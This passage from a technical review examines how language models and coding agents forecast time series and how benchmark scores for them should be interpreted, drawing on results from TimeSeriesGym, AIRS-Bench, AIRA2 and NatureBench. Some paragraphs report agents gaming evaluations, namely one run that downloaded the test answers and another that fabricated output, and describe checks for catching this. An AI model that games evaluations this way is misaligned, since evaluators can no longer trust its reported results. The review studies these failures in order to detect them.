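| Basic prompt with context | 6.63 | 6.15 | 412 |
| With "think step by step" | 7.23 | 6.28 | 453 |
| With a worked example of step-by-step reasoning | 7.62 | 5.37 | 383 |
| With instructions to separate trend, cycle and short-term variation | 7.38 | 5.84 | 410 |
| With those instructions and a worked example | 10.17 | 10.20 | 1,225 |

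No prompt was best for every kind of data. Including a worked example of step-by-step reasoning improved forecasts of temperature and electricity but not of visitors, and the most detailed prompt was by far the worst.

Yang read the replies to find out why. The model often described a procedure and then used only the most recent values. It also made mistakes in calculations with many numbers. With the most detailed prompt, it often estimated the cycle without first subtracting the trend, so adding the parts together counted the trend twice. Some forecasts came out two to three times too high. When another prompt asked for separate short-term and long-term forecasts, the model predicted a negative number of visitors after two or three falling values.

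The experiment does not fully support the title's claim about context. Every prompt included the context, so the results show that adding instructions to reason helped little, but not how much the context itself helped. There is also no last-value forecast to compare with, so even the best prompt may have been no better than repeating the last value.

Park and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4o. Asking the model to describe its method before forecasting led to higher error than LLMTime's plain format on all three datasets, though the difference was small on two of them. Both studies used models from 2024, before models trained to reason at length became common, so their results may not hold for newer ones.

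A model's explanation of its forecast is also poor evidence of how it produced the numbers. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude Opus 4.6 to explain the rule behind its predictions on 20 simple two-column problems. In four of them, the predictions largely fitted the data but the stated rule did not. To find out whether a direct forecast used the weekly cycle, an evaluator should check the forecast values, because the explanation may describe a step the model never carried out.

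### When the text contains information that the numbers lack

Direct forecasts do much better when the answer depends on information in the prompt. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) contains 71 hand-written forecasting tasks of this kind. In one, nothing in the short series suggests that it will fall to zero, but the prompt includes the fact that it measures solar power, which stops at night. In another, the prompt includes a notice that a cash machine will be inaccessible for some days, so withdrawals will be zero.

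The score compares 25 sampled forecasts with the true values, and lower is better. It gives extra weight to the time steps that the text is about and penalises forecasts that break a stated constraint. When prompted to write the forecast directly, Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.159 and GPT-4o scored 0.274. The best numerical method was Chronos, a time-series foundation model, which scored 0.326. ARIMA scored 0.475 and exponential smoothing scored 0.605.

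The advantage came mainly from the text. Williams and colleagues report that the text improved Llama 3.1 405B's score by 67.1 per cent, which implies a score of about 0.48 without it, almost the same as ARIMA's. But even without the text, several Llama 3 models that produced one value at a time beat at least five of the seven numerical methods on most tasks.

GPT-4o had the best average rank but a much worse average score than Llama 3.1 405B, because a few of its forecasts were wildly wrong. Williams and colleagues call a forecast a significant failure if it misses by at least five times the range of the true values, and they cap the penalty for it. One of GPT-4o's failures came from a text that used scientific notation. On tasks with information about causes, GPT-4o's average score was 0.858, worse than the 0.440 scored by ARIMA, which doesn't read the text.

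The benchmark measures how well a model forecasts when it is given text that is both true and essential. In some tasks, Williams and colleagues altered the series to match the text. The numerical methods also lose points for breaking constraints that appear only in the text, which they cannot use. Ordinary news or product descriptions would probably help less, and a tester can measure how much they help by running the same model with and without them.

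### Results for 2026 models

Newer models forecast better from numbers alone, but still have trouble beating simple rules by much. Besides counting the wrong-length lists from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, Liu and colleagues measured how accurate the two models' forecasts were. The table shows each method's scaled error divided by that of the seasonal-naive forecast, so a value above 1 means the method did worse than repeating the last cycle.

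| Method | 30 to 60 values | 480 or 600 values | 720 or 900 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 |
| Best time-series foundation model | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.823 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, told about the future | 0.538 | 1.077 | 1.147 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told about the future | 0.417 | 0.727 | 0.782 |

The first column is the most reliable, because the language models' errors at longer horizons come partly from miscounting. At 30 to 60 values, GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 15 per cent lower than the seasonal-naive forecast's, and Claude's was 3 per cent lower.

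The tasks were also unusually hard. Liu and colleagues kept only those on which every foundation model they tried had missed by at least 10 per cent of the range of the future values. This selection works against the foundation models, yet all four in the final comparison still beat both language models at every horizon. Liu and colleagues also prompted the language models to reply with only the forecast, and ran them at a medium reasoning setting.

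In the last two rows, the prompt included a description of the future. Liu and colleagues derived these descriptions from the true values and included the exact minimum and maximum. The large drop in error shows that the models can turn reliable information into numerical forecasts, but no real user would have information this good. Describing a lasting change in level cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by about two-thirds, while describing a change in the cycle cut it by only 6 per cent.

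The most favourable recent results come from Zhao and colleagues, who gave language models the first fifth of an AI training run and asked them to predict eight later points. The prompt also included the run's settings, a description and parts of its code. On smooth curves of the training loss (the model's error during training), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had skill scores of 0.66 and 0.65 against the last-value forecast. Loss normally falls during training, so the last value is easy to beat here. The best curve-fitting method, a stronger baseline, scored 0.62.

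The best language model scored 0.43 on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, while the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. So noise does not always put language models at a disadvantage, at least when they are strong and are told what they are forecasting. About a third of the lead came from giving the model the description and code.

The advantage shrank when the data were poorer. Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31 on sparsely recorded runs uploaded by volunteers. When Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the progress of a single AI research agent, it did no better than repeating the last value. Adding records of related runs to the prompt cut the error on loss curves by 39 per cent, while a sandbox for running code and a literature search helped little.

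## Judging agents that write and run forecasting code

An agent that trains a model and submits a file can avoid wrong-length lists and arithmetic mistakes, which are common in direct forecasts. But it may also have to install software, fit the training into limited memory and time, and save the right predictions under the right file name. If any of these steps fails, there may be no forecast at all.

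The agent's score also depends on how well it tests its methods on the history before it chooses one.

### Valid and reasonable submissions

*TimeSeriesGym* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 34 challenges for agents that build machine-learning models from time series. Some are forecasting competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the most accurate predictions. In others, the agent classifies heart recordings, finds anomalies or translates research code from one programming language to another. The agent has four hours, 50 steps and a GPU, and it can run a script to check the format of its file before submitting.

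A submission is valid if the grader returns any score for it. To count as "reasonable" in a Kaggle challenge, it must score above the median of the competition's public leaderboard. In the other challenges, the run's log must show a genuine attempt rather than invented output that fits the format. A poor result can therefore count as reasonable in those challenges, while a sound but average one fails in a Kaggle challenge.

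GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, made valid submissions in 57.3 per cent of runs and reasonable ones in 12.5 per cent. It used AIDE, a scaffold that drafts, runs and revises complete programs. The percentages are consistent with 55 valid and 12 reasonable submissions out of 96 runs, three for each of the 32 challenges with published results.

To save money, Cai and colleagues made most of their comparisons on six of the challenges. OpenHands, the other scaffold in the table, is built for general software development.

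| Model and scaffold | Valid (%) | Reasonable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with OpenHands | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with AIDE | 66.7 | 27.8 |
| o3 with AIDE | 94.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with AIDE | 50.0 | 38.9 |

Each row covers only 18 runs. o3 made 17 valid submissions and 6 reasonable ones, while Claude made 9 valid submissions and 7 reasonable ones. The difference in valid submissions is large, but one extra reasonable submission is no basis for ranking Claude above o3. Only one of the six challenges is about forecasting, so o3's valid submission rate of 94.4 per cent mostly reflects its results on other tasks.

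### Runs that never finish

GPT-4.1 with AIDE made at least one valid submission in all 12 Kaggle challenges. It did much worse in the 14 challenges that Cai and colleagues designed, many of which require the agent to work with somebody else's code. Cai and colleagues say in their text that it made no valid submission in 5 of 13, but they list 9 of 14 in their detailed results. Those nine include all five forecasting challenges they designed, such as running the foundation models MOIRAI and Chronos on an existing benchmark.

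Cai and colleagues attribute these missing results to the limits on time and steps. The typical failure has therefore changed from a list of the wrong length to a program that isn't finished in time, which a format checker cannot fix.

The scaffolds caused some of the trouble:

- **AIDE can skip the main part of a program.** Python programs often put their main instructions under a line that tells Python to run them only when the file is started directly. AIDE runs the code in a way that never meets this condition. The program ends without an error, and the language model that reviews the output may accept it. Further attempts at debugging don't help, because there is nothing wrong with the code.
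- **AIDE puts everything in one file.** To use a research repository, its script has to start other programs, and their error messages can get lost.
- **OpenHands can waste steps.** In one run it read through a long model file, 60 lines at a time, to find out how to import the model. The instructions were in the README file.
- **OpenHands tends to stick with its first approach**, even when it isn't working.

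An evaluator can detect the first fault by giving the scaffold a tiny program that writes a file from its main section. If no file appears, every score from that scaffold is suspect.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4.1 needed more time. With 4, 8 and 12 hours, and steps increased in proportion, it made valid submissions in 12, 13 and 11 out of 18 runs, which shows no clear trend. It did improve on other measures, so their conclusion that agents do not improve with more time goes a little too far. With 12 hours, about half the submissions were reasonable, up from 27.8 per cent with four, and the agent passed eight of nine tests in a code-translation challenge, up from five. On the forecasting challenge, its error fell only from 0.33 to 0.31.

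By default, the scaffold reminds the agent before each step how much time it has left. Without the reminders, GPT-4.1 made fewer valid submissions (55.6 per cent) but more reasonable ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that agents rush when they know time is running out. Each setting had only 18 runs, so this hypothesis is worth testing on a larger sample.

### Accuracy on the Kaggle forecasting challenges

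The table shows the errors GPT-4.1 made with AIDE on the six Kaggle challenges that Cai and colleagues class as forecasting. Lower is better, but the error measures differ, so the rows can't be compared with one another.

| Challenge | Measure | Best of three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 (retail sales) | Weighted RMSSE | 0.82 | 3.13 |
| Optiver (share-price volatility) | Root mean squared percentage error | 0.28 | 0.30 |
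| ASHRAE (energy use of buildings) | Root mean squared logarithmic error | 1.02 | 1.92 |
| Online product sales | Same | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Restaurant visitors | Same | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Russian housing market | Same | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The M5 results vary most. If all three runs produced a score, the two worse ones must have averaged about 4.3, which anyone who saw only the best run would miss. A file of zeros could easily score that badly. For example, if a shop's daily sales stay near 100 and typically change by 20 from one day to the next, forecasting zero misses by about 100, a scaled error of 5. The errors alone don't show whether GPT-4.1 submitted zeros, but opening the file would.

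Even the 0.82 is hard to judge, because Cai and colleagues do not report scores for the last-value or seasonal-naive forecasts. As with MASE, a result below 1 does not mean that the agent beat the last-value forecast over the test period. Shop sales tend to follow a weekly cycle, so the seasonal-naive forecast is the harder baseline to beat. Baseline scores from the original competition would be only a rough guide, because Cai and colleagues use their own training-test split and their own version of the grader.

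Optiver has the same gap. The obvious baseline is the volatility of the most recent period, carried forward. Readers can still compare the agents' performance on a version of the challenge with missing data, which is the only forecasting task in the six-challenge subset.

| Model and scaffold | Best run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with AIDE | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 with AIDE | 0.33 | 0.33 |
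| o3 with AIDE | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 with OpenHands | 0.64 | 0.64 |

o3 was by far the most reliable at submitting something, but its error here was about 70 per cent higher than Claude's.

The 0.64 may not reflect any forecasting. A forecast of zero scores exactly 1 on this measure, and a well-chosen constant does better. If the true volatilities follow a log-normal distribution and about two-thirds of them lie within a factor of two of the median, the best single constant scores about 0.62. The real spread may be different, so this doesn't prove that OpenHands submitted a constant, but the file is worth checking for one.

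### How much repeated attempts help

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 research tasks, three of them about forecasting. The agent receives the data and the grading script but no starting code. It has 24 hours and one GPU to train a model and save its predictions as a file. Lupidi and colleagues ran each of 14 agents at least ten times on every task.

Several agents used the same language model in different scaffolds, so comparing their valid-submission rates shows how much the scaffold matters. In the first column, the model writes one program and cannot revise it. In greedy search, the scaffold repeatedly drafts, debugs and improves programs, starting from the best so far. In ReAct, the model works in one continuous session and sees the result of each command before choosing the next.

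| Model | One attempt (%) | Greedy search (%) | ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 64.0 | 85.6 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 18.3 | 78.1 | 79.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.0 | 84.0 | – |
| CWM (a Meta model for code) | 12.3 | 73.5 | 91.0 |
| Devstral | 5.8 | 50.0 | – |

GPT-4o's rate more than quadrupled with the same model. Most of its first programs failed, but it could evidently fix many of them. A test that allows only one attempt will therefore make an agent look much less capable than it would be if it could read error messages and had time to respond to them.

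The paper gives two values for the overall rate, 55.1 per cent in the text and 59.3 per cent in a figure caption. The 14 agents' individual rates average 55.1 per cent, so that value better describes a typical agent. The caption's value may come from pooling all runs, which would give more weight to agents with more runs, or from an earlier draft. Lupidi and colleagues do not break the rates down by task, so we don't know how often the agents failed on forecasting in particular.

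Here, too, a less reliable agent was more accurate than the most reliable one. CWM with ReAct had the highest rate of valid submissions, but its average score was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the worst valid result and 1 is the best published result. gpt-oss-120b with greedy search scored 0.40, although it failed to produce a valid submission twice as often.

### Three forecasting tasks

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested a newer agent on the same tasks. The agent, AIRA2, runs Gemini 3.0 Pro on eight GPUs for 72 hours, and several copies of the model improve one another's programs. The table compares its three runs on each forecasting task with the best published result and the best run of an agent that used the older greedy search.

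| Task | Horizon | Measure | Published best | Greedy search, best run | AIRA2, best run | AIRA2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 5 weeks | MAE | 576 | 749 (GPT-5) | 806 | 1,060 |
| Rideshare | 48 hours | MAE | 1.185 | 1.153 (CWM) | 1.066 | 1.153 |
| Wikipedia traffic | 59 days | MASE | 0.622 | 4.3 × 10¹¹ (gpt-oss-120b) | 4.7 × 10¹¹ | 4.7 × 10¹¹ |

No agent came close to the published result on solar power forecasting. GPT-5's best run had an error 30 per cent higher, and AIRA2's best was 40 per cent higher. But GPT-5 had ten runs and AIRA2 only three, which gave GPT-5 more chances of a low error. AIRA2 did better on average, with an error of 1,060 against 1,290 for GPT-5.

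Rideshare is the only forecasting task on which the agents succeeded. The data are 2,304 hourly series on Uber and Lyft rides, covering about three weeks in late 2018. AIRA2's best run averaged the forecasts of eight neural networks, and its error was 10 per cent below the published best. The other two runs had a mean error of about 1.20, slightly worse than the published best. CWM had already beaten the published best with a single small neural network.

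The published "state of the art" result was easier to beat than that label suggests, because it comes from a time-series foundation model that had not been trained on this dataset, while the agents could train on it. A statistical method fitted to the same history would be a fairer comparison. The dataset also mixes prices, ride requests and other quantities, so the series with the largest numbers probably dominate the MAE.

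Neither paper gives a last-value score for rideshare. AIRA2's best run would have a skill score of 0.11 if the last-value forecast had an error of 1.2, and 0.47 if the error were 2.0. The last-value forecast would be very hard to beat if prices rarely changed, but easy to beat if ride requests followed a strong daily cycle. Until somebody runs the baseline, the result shows only that the agent beat one foundation model.

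AIRA2's error of several hundred billion on Wikipedia traffic is almost certainly a product of the measure, because MASE divides by zero for pages whose daily count never changed. If the grader avoids this by adding machine epsilon, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, to the divisor, a combined error of about 15 visits a day across all the unchanging pages would be enough to produce that score. Forecasts for the rest of the dataset's 145,063 pages would then have almost no effect on it.

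The published 0.622 must come from a calculation that treats such pages differently, so the two numbers aren't comparable. A tester could have noticed this in advance by running the last-value forecast through the grader. Scoring the unchanging pages separately, with MAE, would fix the problem.

AIRA2's scores suggest how often it submitted a usable file. On the Wikipedia task, its average score on a scale from worst to published best is exactly two-thirds of its best score, even though its average and best raw errors are the same. Lupidi and colleagues count a failed run as zero, so one of the three runs probably failed. The scores for the other two tasks rule out a failure, so AIRA2 probably made eight valid submissions out of nine.

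### How the agent chooses its forecast

Most agents that try many programs hold back part of the training data and submit the program with the lowest error on it. A bug in this step can be worse than a bug in the forecast, because the agent will prefer whichever program has the bug.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a case from a Kaggle competition on chatbot preferences. The agent's program stored the correct answers as text but configured the scoring function for numbers, so the function returned an error of 0.0 for any prediction. A search that relies on such scores would keep this program as its best and never replace it.

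In AIRA2, the scaffold scores every program the agent writes. It sets aside two parts of the training data and hides their answers from the agent, then uses one part to guide the search and the other to choose the final submission. On 30 Kaggle competitions, this agent ranked on average at the 71.8th percentile of human entrants after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72. When the agent scored its own programs, it reached about the 57th percentile and didn't improve after the first day.

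Few of these competitions are about forecasting, and AIRA2 selects the hidden data at random, which would need to change for a time series. If it removes random hours from a series, the program can fill each gap from the hours on both sides, which is much easier than predicting the future. In a random walk, the typical error is about 0.7 of an hourly step for a single missing hour and about 6.9 steps for a forecast 48 hours ahead. A method that fills gaps well could therefore win the comparison and still forecast badly.

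The greedy-search scaffold in AIRS-Bench carries a similar risk. Its instructions recommend five-fold cross-validation "only if that's an appropriate evaluation". In this method, the program predicts each fifth of the data after training on the other four. It is usually inappropriate for forecasting, because in most folds the program would train on data from after the period it predicts. When reading an agent's code, an evaluator should check that the validation period comes after the training period and is as long as the horizon. If an agent reports a very low validation error and then scores badly on the test, its validation period has often failed this check.

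Agents can also find the answers elsewhere. AIRA2 beat the published best on 11 of the 20 tasks, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues read its code and considered only six of those results clean. On a set of financial questions, one run had downloaded the answers from the internet and looked them up. They found no such problem with the rideshare forecast. Agents could do the same in forecasting, because the true values of many test series are public, and agents in TimeSeriesGym have internet access. Cai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was about as familiar with TimeSeriesGym's challenges as with those of an older Kaggle benchmark, which does not rule out that it remembered some of them.

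### Code that runs but leads to a wrong answer

*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, June 2026) examines what agents do with code that works. It asks them multiple-choice questions, such as whether a series has a trend or which of two series has the larger cycle, so the results don't measure forecasting accuracy. But an agent has to answer much the same questions before it can choose a forecasting method.

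The study compared three set-ups. In the first, the model reads the numbers in its prompt and cannot run code. In the second, it can analyse the data with Python but doesn't see the numbers unless it prints them. In the third, it sees the numbers in its prompt and can run Python. The table gives the share of correct answers on two sets of questions, TimeSeriesExam and TSFU.

| Questions and model | Numbers only (%) | Code only (%) | Both (%) | Guessing (%) |
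|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b | 65.3 | 70.4 | 78.0 | 40.1 |
| TimeSeriesExam, Qwen3-Next-80B | 63.5 | 56.4 | 68.1 | 40.1 |
| TSFU, gpt-oss-120b | 55.6 | 63.0 | 65.6 | 29.3 |

Having both code and the numbers was best every time. Code alone made Qwen3 worse, which Rechtorík and colleagues attribute to its weaker programming. Code helped most on questions that need a statistical test. When the question was whether a series is stationary (keeps the same average and spread over time), accuracy was 46 per cent with code only and 28 per cent with numbers only. Reading the numbers worked better for sudden breaks in a series, with 52 per cent accuracy compared with 44 per cent for code only.

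To find out why answers were wrong, Rechtorík and colleagues made a list of problems and had a language model check every answer for them. An answer can have several problems, and a correct answer can have some too.

| Problem | Numbers only (%) | Code only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands a key concept | 40 | 32 | 31 |
| Chooses an unsuitable strategy | 33 | 10 | 9 |
| Right strategy, wrong method or threshold | 7 | 24 | 19 |
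| Makes an unsupported assumption | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Misinterprets its results | 40 | 33 | 32 |
| Answers without enough evidence | 47 | 30 | 25 |
| Coding mistake that affects the result | – | 4 | 3 |

With code, the models chose an unsuitable strategy much less often, but they more often picked the right kind of analysis and got a detail wrong, such as by using an arbitrary threshold. In one example, an agent measured the period of a square wave by counting sign changes. Its program ran without errors, but the wave stopped crossing zero halfway through, and the agent took this to mean that the pattern had ended.

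Coding mistakes were rare by comparison, so code that runs without errors is weak evidence of a sound forecast. An agent could write working code that tests for a weekly cycle with too strict a threshold, miss the cycle, and submit a flat forecast.

A few answers had no analysis behind them. In one run, the agent's code kept failing with syntax errors, so the agent assumed that two series were positively correlated and chose that answer, which happened to be right. Agents with code only were 42 per cent accurate when they did not base their answer on code, compared with 64 per cent overall.

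The problem rates are approximate. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, which had also produced many of the answers. In a check of only 36 examples, it agreed with human labels 90.3 per cent of the time, and the two human annotators agreed with each other moderately. High agreement is also easy to reach when many of the problems are rare, because a judge that always answered "no" would usually be right.

### Which failures have become rarer

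Of all the failures, code has come closest to eliminating wrong-length output. Once GPT-5.6 Sol had tools, its long forecasts, described earlier, were always the right length. Results from Kaggle-style tasks are consistent with this, since the missing submissions in TimeSeriesGym came from runs that hit a limit.

Crashes are also less of an obstacle now, largely because scaffolds let the agent see the error and try again. AIRS-Bench is the best evidence for this because it keeps the model fixed. The effect of newer models is harder to isolate. In the same AIRA2 scaffold, replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 raised the average Kaggle ranking after 24 hours from the 71.8th to the 81.5th percentile. That result measures general model-building, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not publish a forecasting comparison between the two models.

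It is unclear how much of the improvement on rideshare comes from a better agent. AIRA2 used a newer model, a different scaffold, and 576 GPU-hours per run, 24 times as many as the agents in AIRS-Bench. Running the old scaffold with the new model on the old budget would separate these effects.

The evidence does not show whether coding agents now forecast better than simple methods. TimeSeriesGym and the two papers with AIRS-Bench results do not report how a last-value or seasonal-naive forecast does on the same test data, or how many submitted forecasts were flat. Both results could be obtained from the saved prediction files without rerunning any agents.

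## Interpreting a score near zero

Two agents can both score close to zero for very different reasons. On AIRS-Bench, Devstral with a single attempt averaged 0.018, mostly because about 94 per cent of its runs produced no usable file. *NatureBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 90 tasks based on papers from *Nature*'s sister journals. Claude Opus 4.7 had a median score of −0.007 there, meaning it came within 1 per cent of the best published result on a typical task.

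### What zero means on different scales

The table below includes a third benchmark. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, tested how well agents build models that predict medical outcomes.

| Score | Result that scores 0 | Other results that score 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid-output rate | No run returned output the grader could score | None |
| Accuracy within a tolerance | No value came close enough to the true one | Often, invalid output |
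| Multiple-choice accuracy | No answer was right | Unanswered questions, under some rules |
| Skill score | Same error as the baseline | Invalid output, under some rules |
| Auto-MD-bench | No better than an uninformative prediction | Worse predictions and invalid output |
| AIRS-Bench | The worst valid run of any agent | Invalid output |
| *NatureBench* | Same result as the best published method | None, because invalid output scores −1 |

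Accuracy within a tolerance depends heavily on the tolerance. In the grid-load task from the first section, the last-value forecast differs from the true loads by 0.11 to 0.71 per cent, so its accuracy is zero with a tolerance of 0.1 per cent and 100 per cent with a tolerance of 1 per cent. To interpret a report that an agent had "0 per cent forecasting accuracy", a reader therefore needs to know the tolerance and how the last-value forecast scored under the same rule.

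### Ten runs with four different averages

Suppose an agent attempts ten forecasting tasks. Six runs return nothing the grader can score, and two return exact copies of the last-value forecast. Of the other two, one has an error 20 per cent lower than the last-value forecast's, and one has an error 50 per cent higher. The four valid runs have skill scores of 0, 0, 0.2 and −0.5.

Forty per cent of the runs produce valid output, and 10 per cent of all runs beat the baseline. The mean skill depends on how the evaluator treats the 60 per cent without valid output.

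| Rule | Calculation | Mean skill |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out invalid runs | (0 + 0 + 0.2 − 0.5) / 4 | −0.075 |
| Set invalid runs and losses to 0 | 0.2 / 10 | 0.02 |
| Substitute the last-value forecast for invalid runs | (0 + 0 + 0.2 − 0.5) / 10 | −0.03 |
| Set invalid runs to −1 | (−6 + 0 + 0 + 0.2 − 0.5) / 10 | −0.63 |

The agent forecast about as well as the last-value rule in only two runs, and usually it didn't forecast at all. Three of the four results are still close to zero, so a score near zero doesn't show that the agent forecasts as well as the rule.

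The rules also reward different things. Suppose the developer fixes the output format, and the six failed runs now return copies of the last-value forecast. The valid-output rate rises to 100 per cent, and the mean under the −1 rule rises from −0.63 to −0.03. The means under the two rules above it in the table don't change, so a developer who tracked only one of those means would conclude that the fix had achieved nothing.

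A worse side effect of setting losses to zero is that it removes the penalty for wild forecasts. An agent that halves the baseline's error on half its tasks and has ten times the baseline's error on the rest has skill scores of 0.5 and −9. Its true mean score is −4.25, but setting losses to zero raises the mean to 0.25, far better than the score of the agent in the example.

Substituting the baseline's forecast, as recommended earlier for tests of a single agent, avoids this problem as long as the valid-output rate appears next to the score.

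### AIRS-Bench measures from the worst run

Lupidi and colleagues had to combine tasks with very different measures, so they put every result on a common scale. They first transform each raw score s:

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − optimum|

The optimum is the best possible score, such as 0 for an error or 1 for accuracy. The normalised score is then:

(φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published best) − φ(worst))

"Worst" is the worst score from any agent's valid runs on that task. A result gets more than 1 if it beats the published best. The logarithm gives equal credit for equal proportional gains, so cutting an error from 10 to 1 counts as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.1.

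Suppose the worst error on a task is 10, the published best is 1 and a naive forecast has an error of 2. The naive forecast's normalised score is (log₁₀ 10 − log₁₀ 2) / (log₁₀ 10 − log₁₀ 1) = 0.70. The last column of the table gives the same forecasts' scores if one agent in the comparison has an error of 1,000.

| Error | Skill against the naive forecast | Normalised score, worst error 10 | Normalised score, worst error 1,000 |
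|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A one-line rule scores 0.70 on this task, even though that score appears to be most of the way to the state of the art. A single terrible run by one agent also raises every other agent's score without improving any of their forecasts. If the ten runs above came from this task, with a worst error of 10, their mean normalised score would be 0.27.

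A score near zero on this scale therefore usually means that most runs failed or that their results were close to the worst in the comparison, not that the agent did about as well as the naive forecast. Because failed runs count as zero, dividing an agent's mean score by its valid-submission rate gives a rough estimate of how good its valid submissions were. The last column below shows this estimate.

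| Model and scaffold | Valid submissions (%) | Mean normalised score | Estimated score per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral, one attempt | 5.8 | 0.018 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 18.3 | 0.057 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 79.5 | 0.178 | 0.22 |
| Devstral, greedy search | 50.0 | 0.179 | 0.36 |

The two agents in the bottom rows have nearly the same score. GPT-4o with ReAct usually submitted something, but its submissions were poor. Devstral with greedy search failed half the time but did considerably better when it succeeded. Estimating performance from successful runs alone is crude, since an agent may succeed mainly on the easier tasks, but it is enough to show that Devstral scored only 0.018 mostly because its programs often failed to run.

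A faulty measure can push every agent's score towards zero. On the Wikipedia task described in the previous section, for example, the agents' enormous errors stretched the scale. With a published best of 0.622 and a worst error of 10¹², an agent that halved the worst error would score only about 0.02. The five hardest tasks on AIRS-Bench had an average score of 0.02 across all agents. That could reflect weak models, failed runs or a similarly stretched scale, and telling these apart requires the raw scores for each task.

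These results come from 2024 and 2025 models. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) ran the newer Qwen3.6-27B in an improved version of the greedy-search scaffold. It scored 0.684, compared with 0.402 for the best agent in the original paper. The two scores are only roughly comparable if the papers used different worst runs to set the zero point.

### Failed runs that score zero or minus one

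Zhou and colleagues publish every average twice, once with invalid runs set to zero and once without them. Their benchmark has 15 tasks, such as predicting from patient records who will develop a disease or how long patients will survive. For each task they calculate:

score = (m − m₀) / (1 − m₀), limited to between 0 and 1

Here m is the model's result and m₀ is the result of uninformative "null" predictions. For many of the tasks, m is the AUROC, the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a patient who has the outcome than for one who doesn't. Null predictions have an AUROC of 0.5, so a model with an AUROC of 0.75 gets a score of 0.5.

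Four agents, all running Qwen3.8 Flash, attempted each task three times. The simple baselines are standard methods with fixed settings, mainly gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks.

| System | Valid runs | Mean, invalid runs as 0 | Mean, valid runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 45 of 45 | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| Codex | 45 of 45 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| Simple baseline models | – | 0.487 | 0.487 |
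| AIDE | 45 of 45 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 33 of 45 | 0.355 | 0.467 |

Reporting both averages shows that AI Scientist v2 builds models about as good as AIDE's and that its weakness is failing to submit them. The penalised average alone would make it look much worse at modelling.

An agent can score 0 without forecasting anything, because each task comes with a file of null predictions in the required format, and submitting that file unchanged counts as a valid run. AIDE scores far above zero but slightly below the simple baseline models, which score 0.487. If 0.487 were the zero point instead, Codex would score 0.06 and AIDE −0.03.

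Raising negative scores to zero also discards information. A model with an AUROC of 0.2 scores 0, the same as a crashed run. But the model can tell patients apart and ranks them in reverse, probably because somebody swapped the labels. Reversing its predictions would give an AUROC of 0.8 and a score of 0.6.

*NatureBench* gives failed runs −1 instead. Its score is the relative gap between the agent's result and the best published one. For an error, this gap is 1 − (agent's error / published error), which is a skill score with the published method as the baseline. For a measure like accuracy, −1 is the lowest possible score because it corresponds to an accuracy of zero. Scores based on error have no lower limit, so an agent with three times the published error scores −2, which is lower than the score for submitting nothing.

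This happens often enough to distort the averages.

| Agent | Tasks with a valid score (%) | Mean, all tasks | Mean, valid only | Median, all tasks | Median, valid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | −4.54 | −4.54 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4 | −2.81 | −3.14 | −0.055 | 0.001 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | −10.11 | −10.88 | −0.142 | −0.087 |

Counting Kimi's failures raised its mean score from −10.88 to −10.11 but lowered its median. A few huge errors dominate all these means, so *NatureBench* ranks agents by how often they match or clearly beat the published result and uses the median only as a supplement.

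A run can also get −1 for taking a shortcut, such as fabricating output. A language model checks each run afterward, and any run it flags loses its score. GPT-5.5 has no valid score on 14 tasks, 13 of them because its runs were disqualified this way. A reader who saw only the −1s would probably assume that the code had failed.

### Multiple-choice accuracy far below chance

For multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of random guessing is the useful reference point. Some of the lowest accuracies on TemporalBench are so far below it that guessing cannot explain them.

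TemporalBench has three multiple-choice questions about the future of each series: whether its level will be higher, lower or similar; whether its volatility will increase, decrease or stay constant; and whether its seasonal pattern will stay fixed, shift or be absent. Each question has a fourth option, "Uncertain", so random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time.

CAMEL with GPT-4o correctly answered one of the 132 questions about retail series without context (0.76 per cent). TimeSeriesScientist correctly answered four of the 150 questions about laboratory series (2.67 per cent). Random guessing would give about 33 and 37 right answers, respectively.

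The binomial distribution gives the probability of doing this badly by guessing. For at most one right answer out of 132, it is:

0.75¹³² + 132 × 0.25 × 0.75¹³¹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

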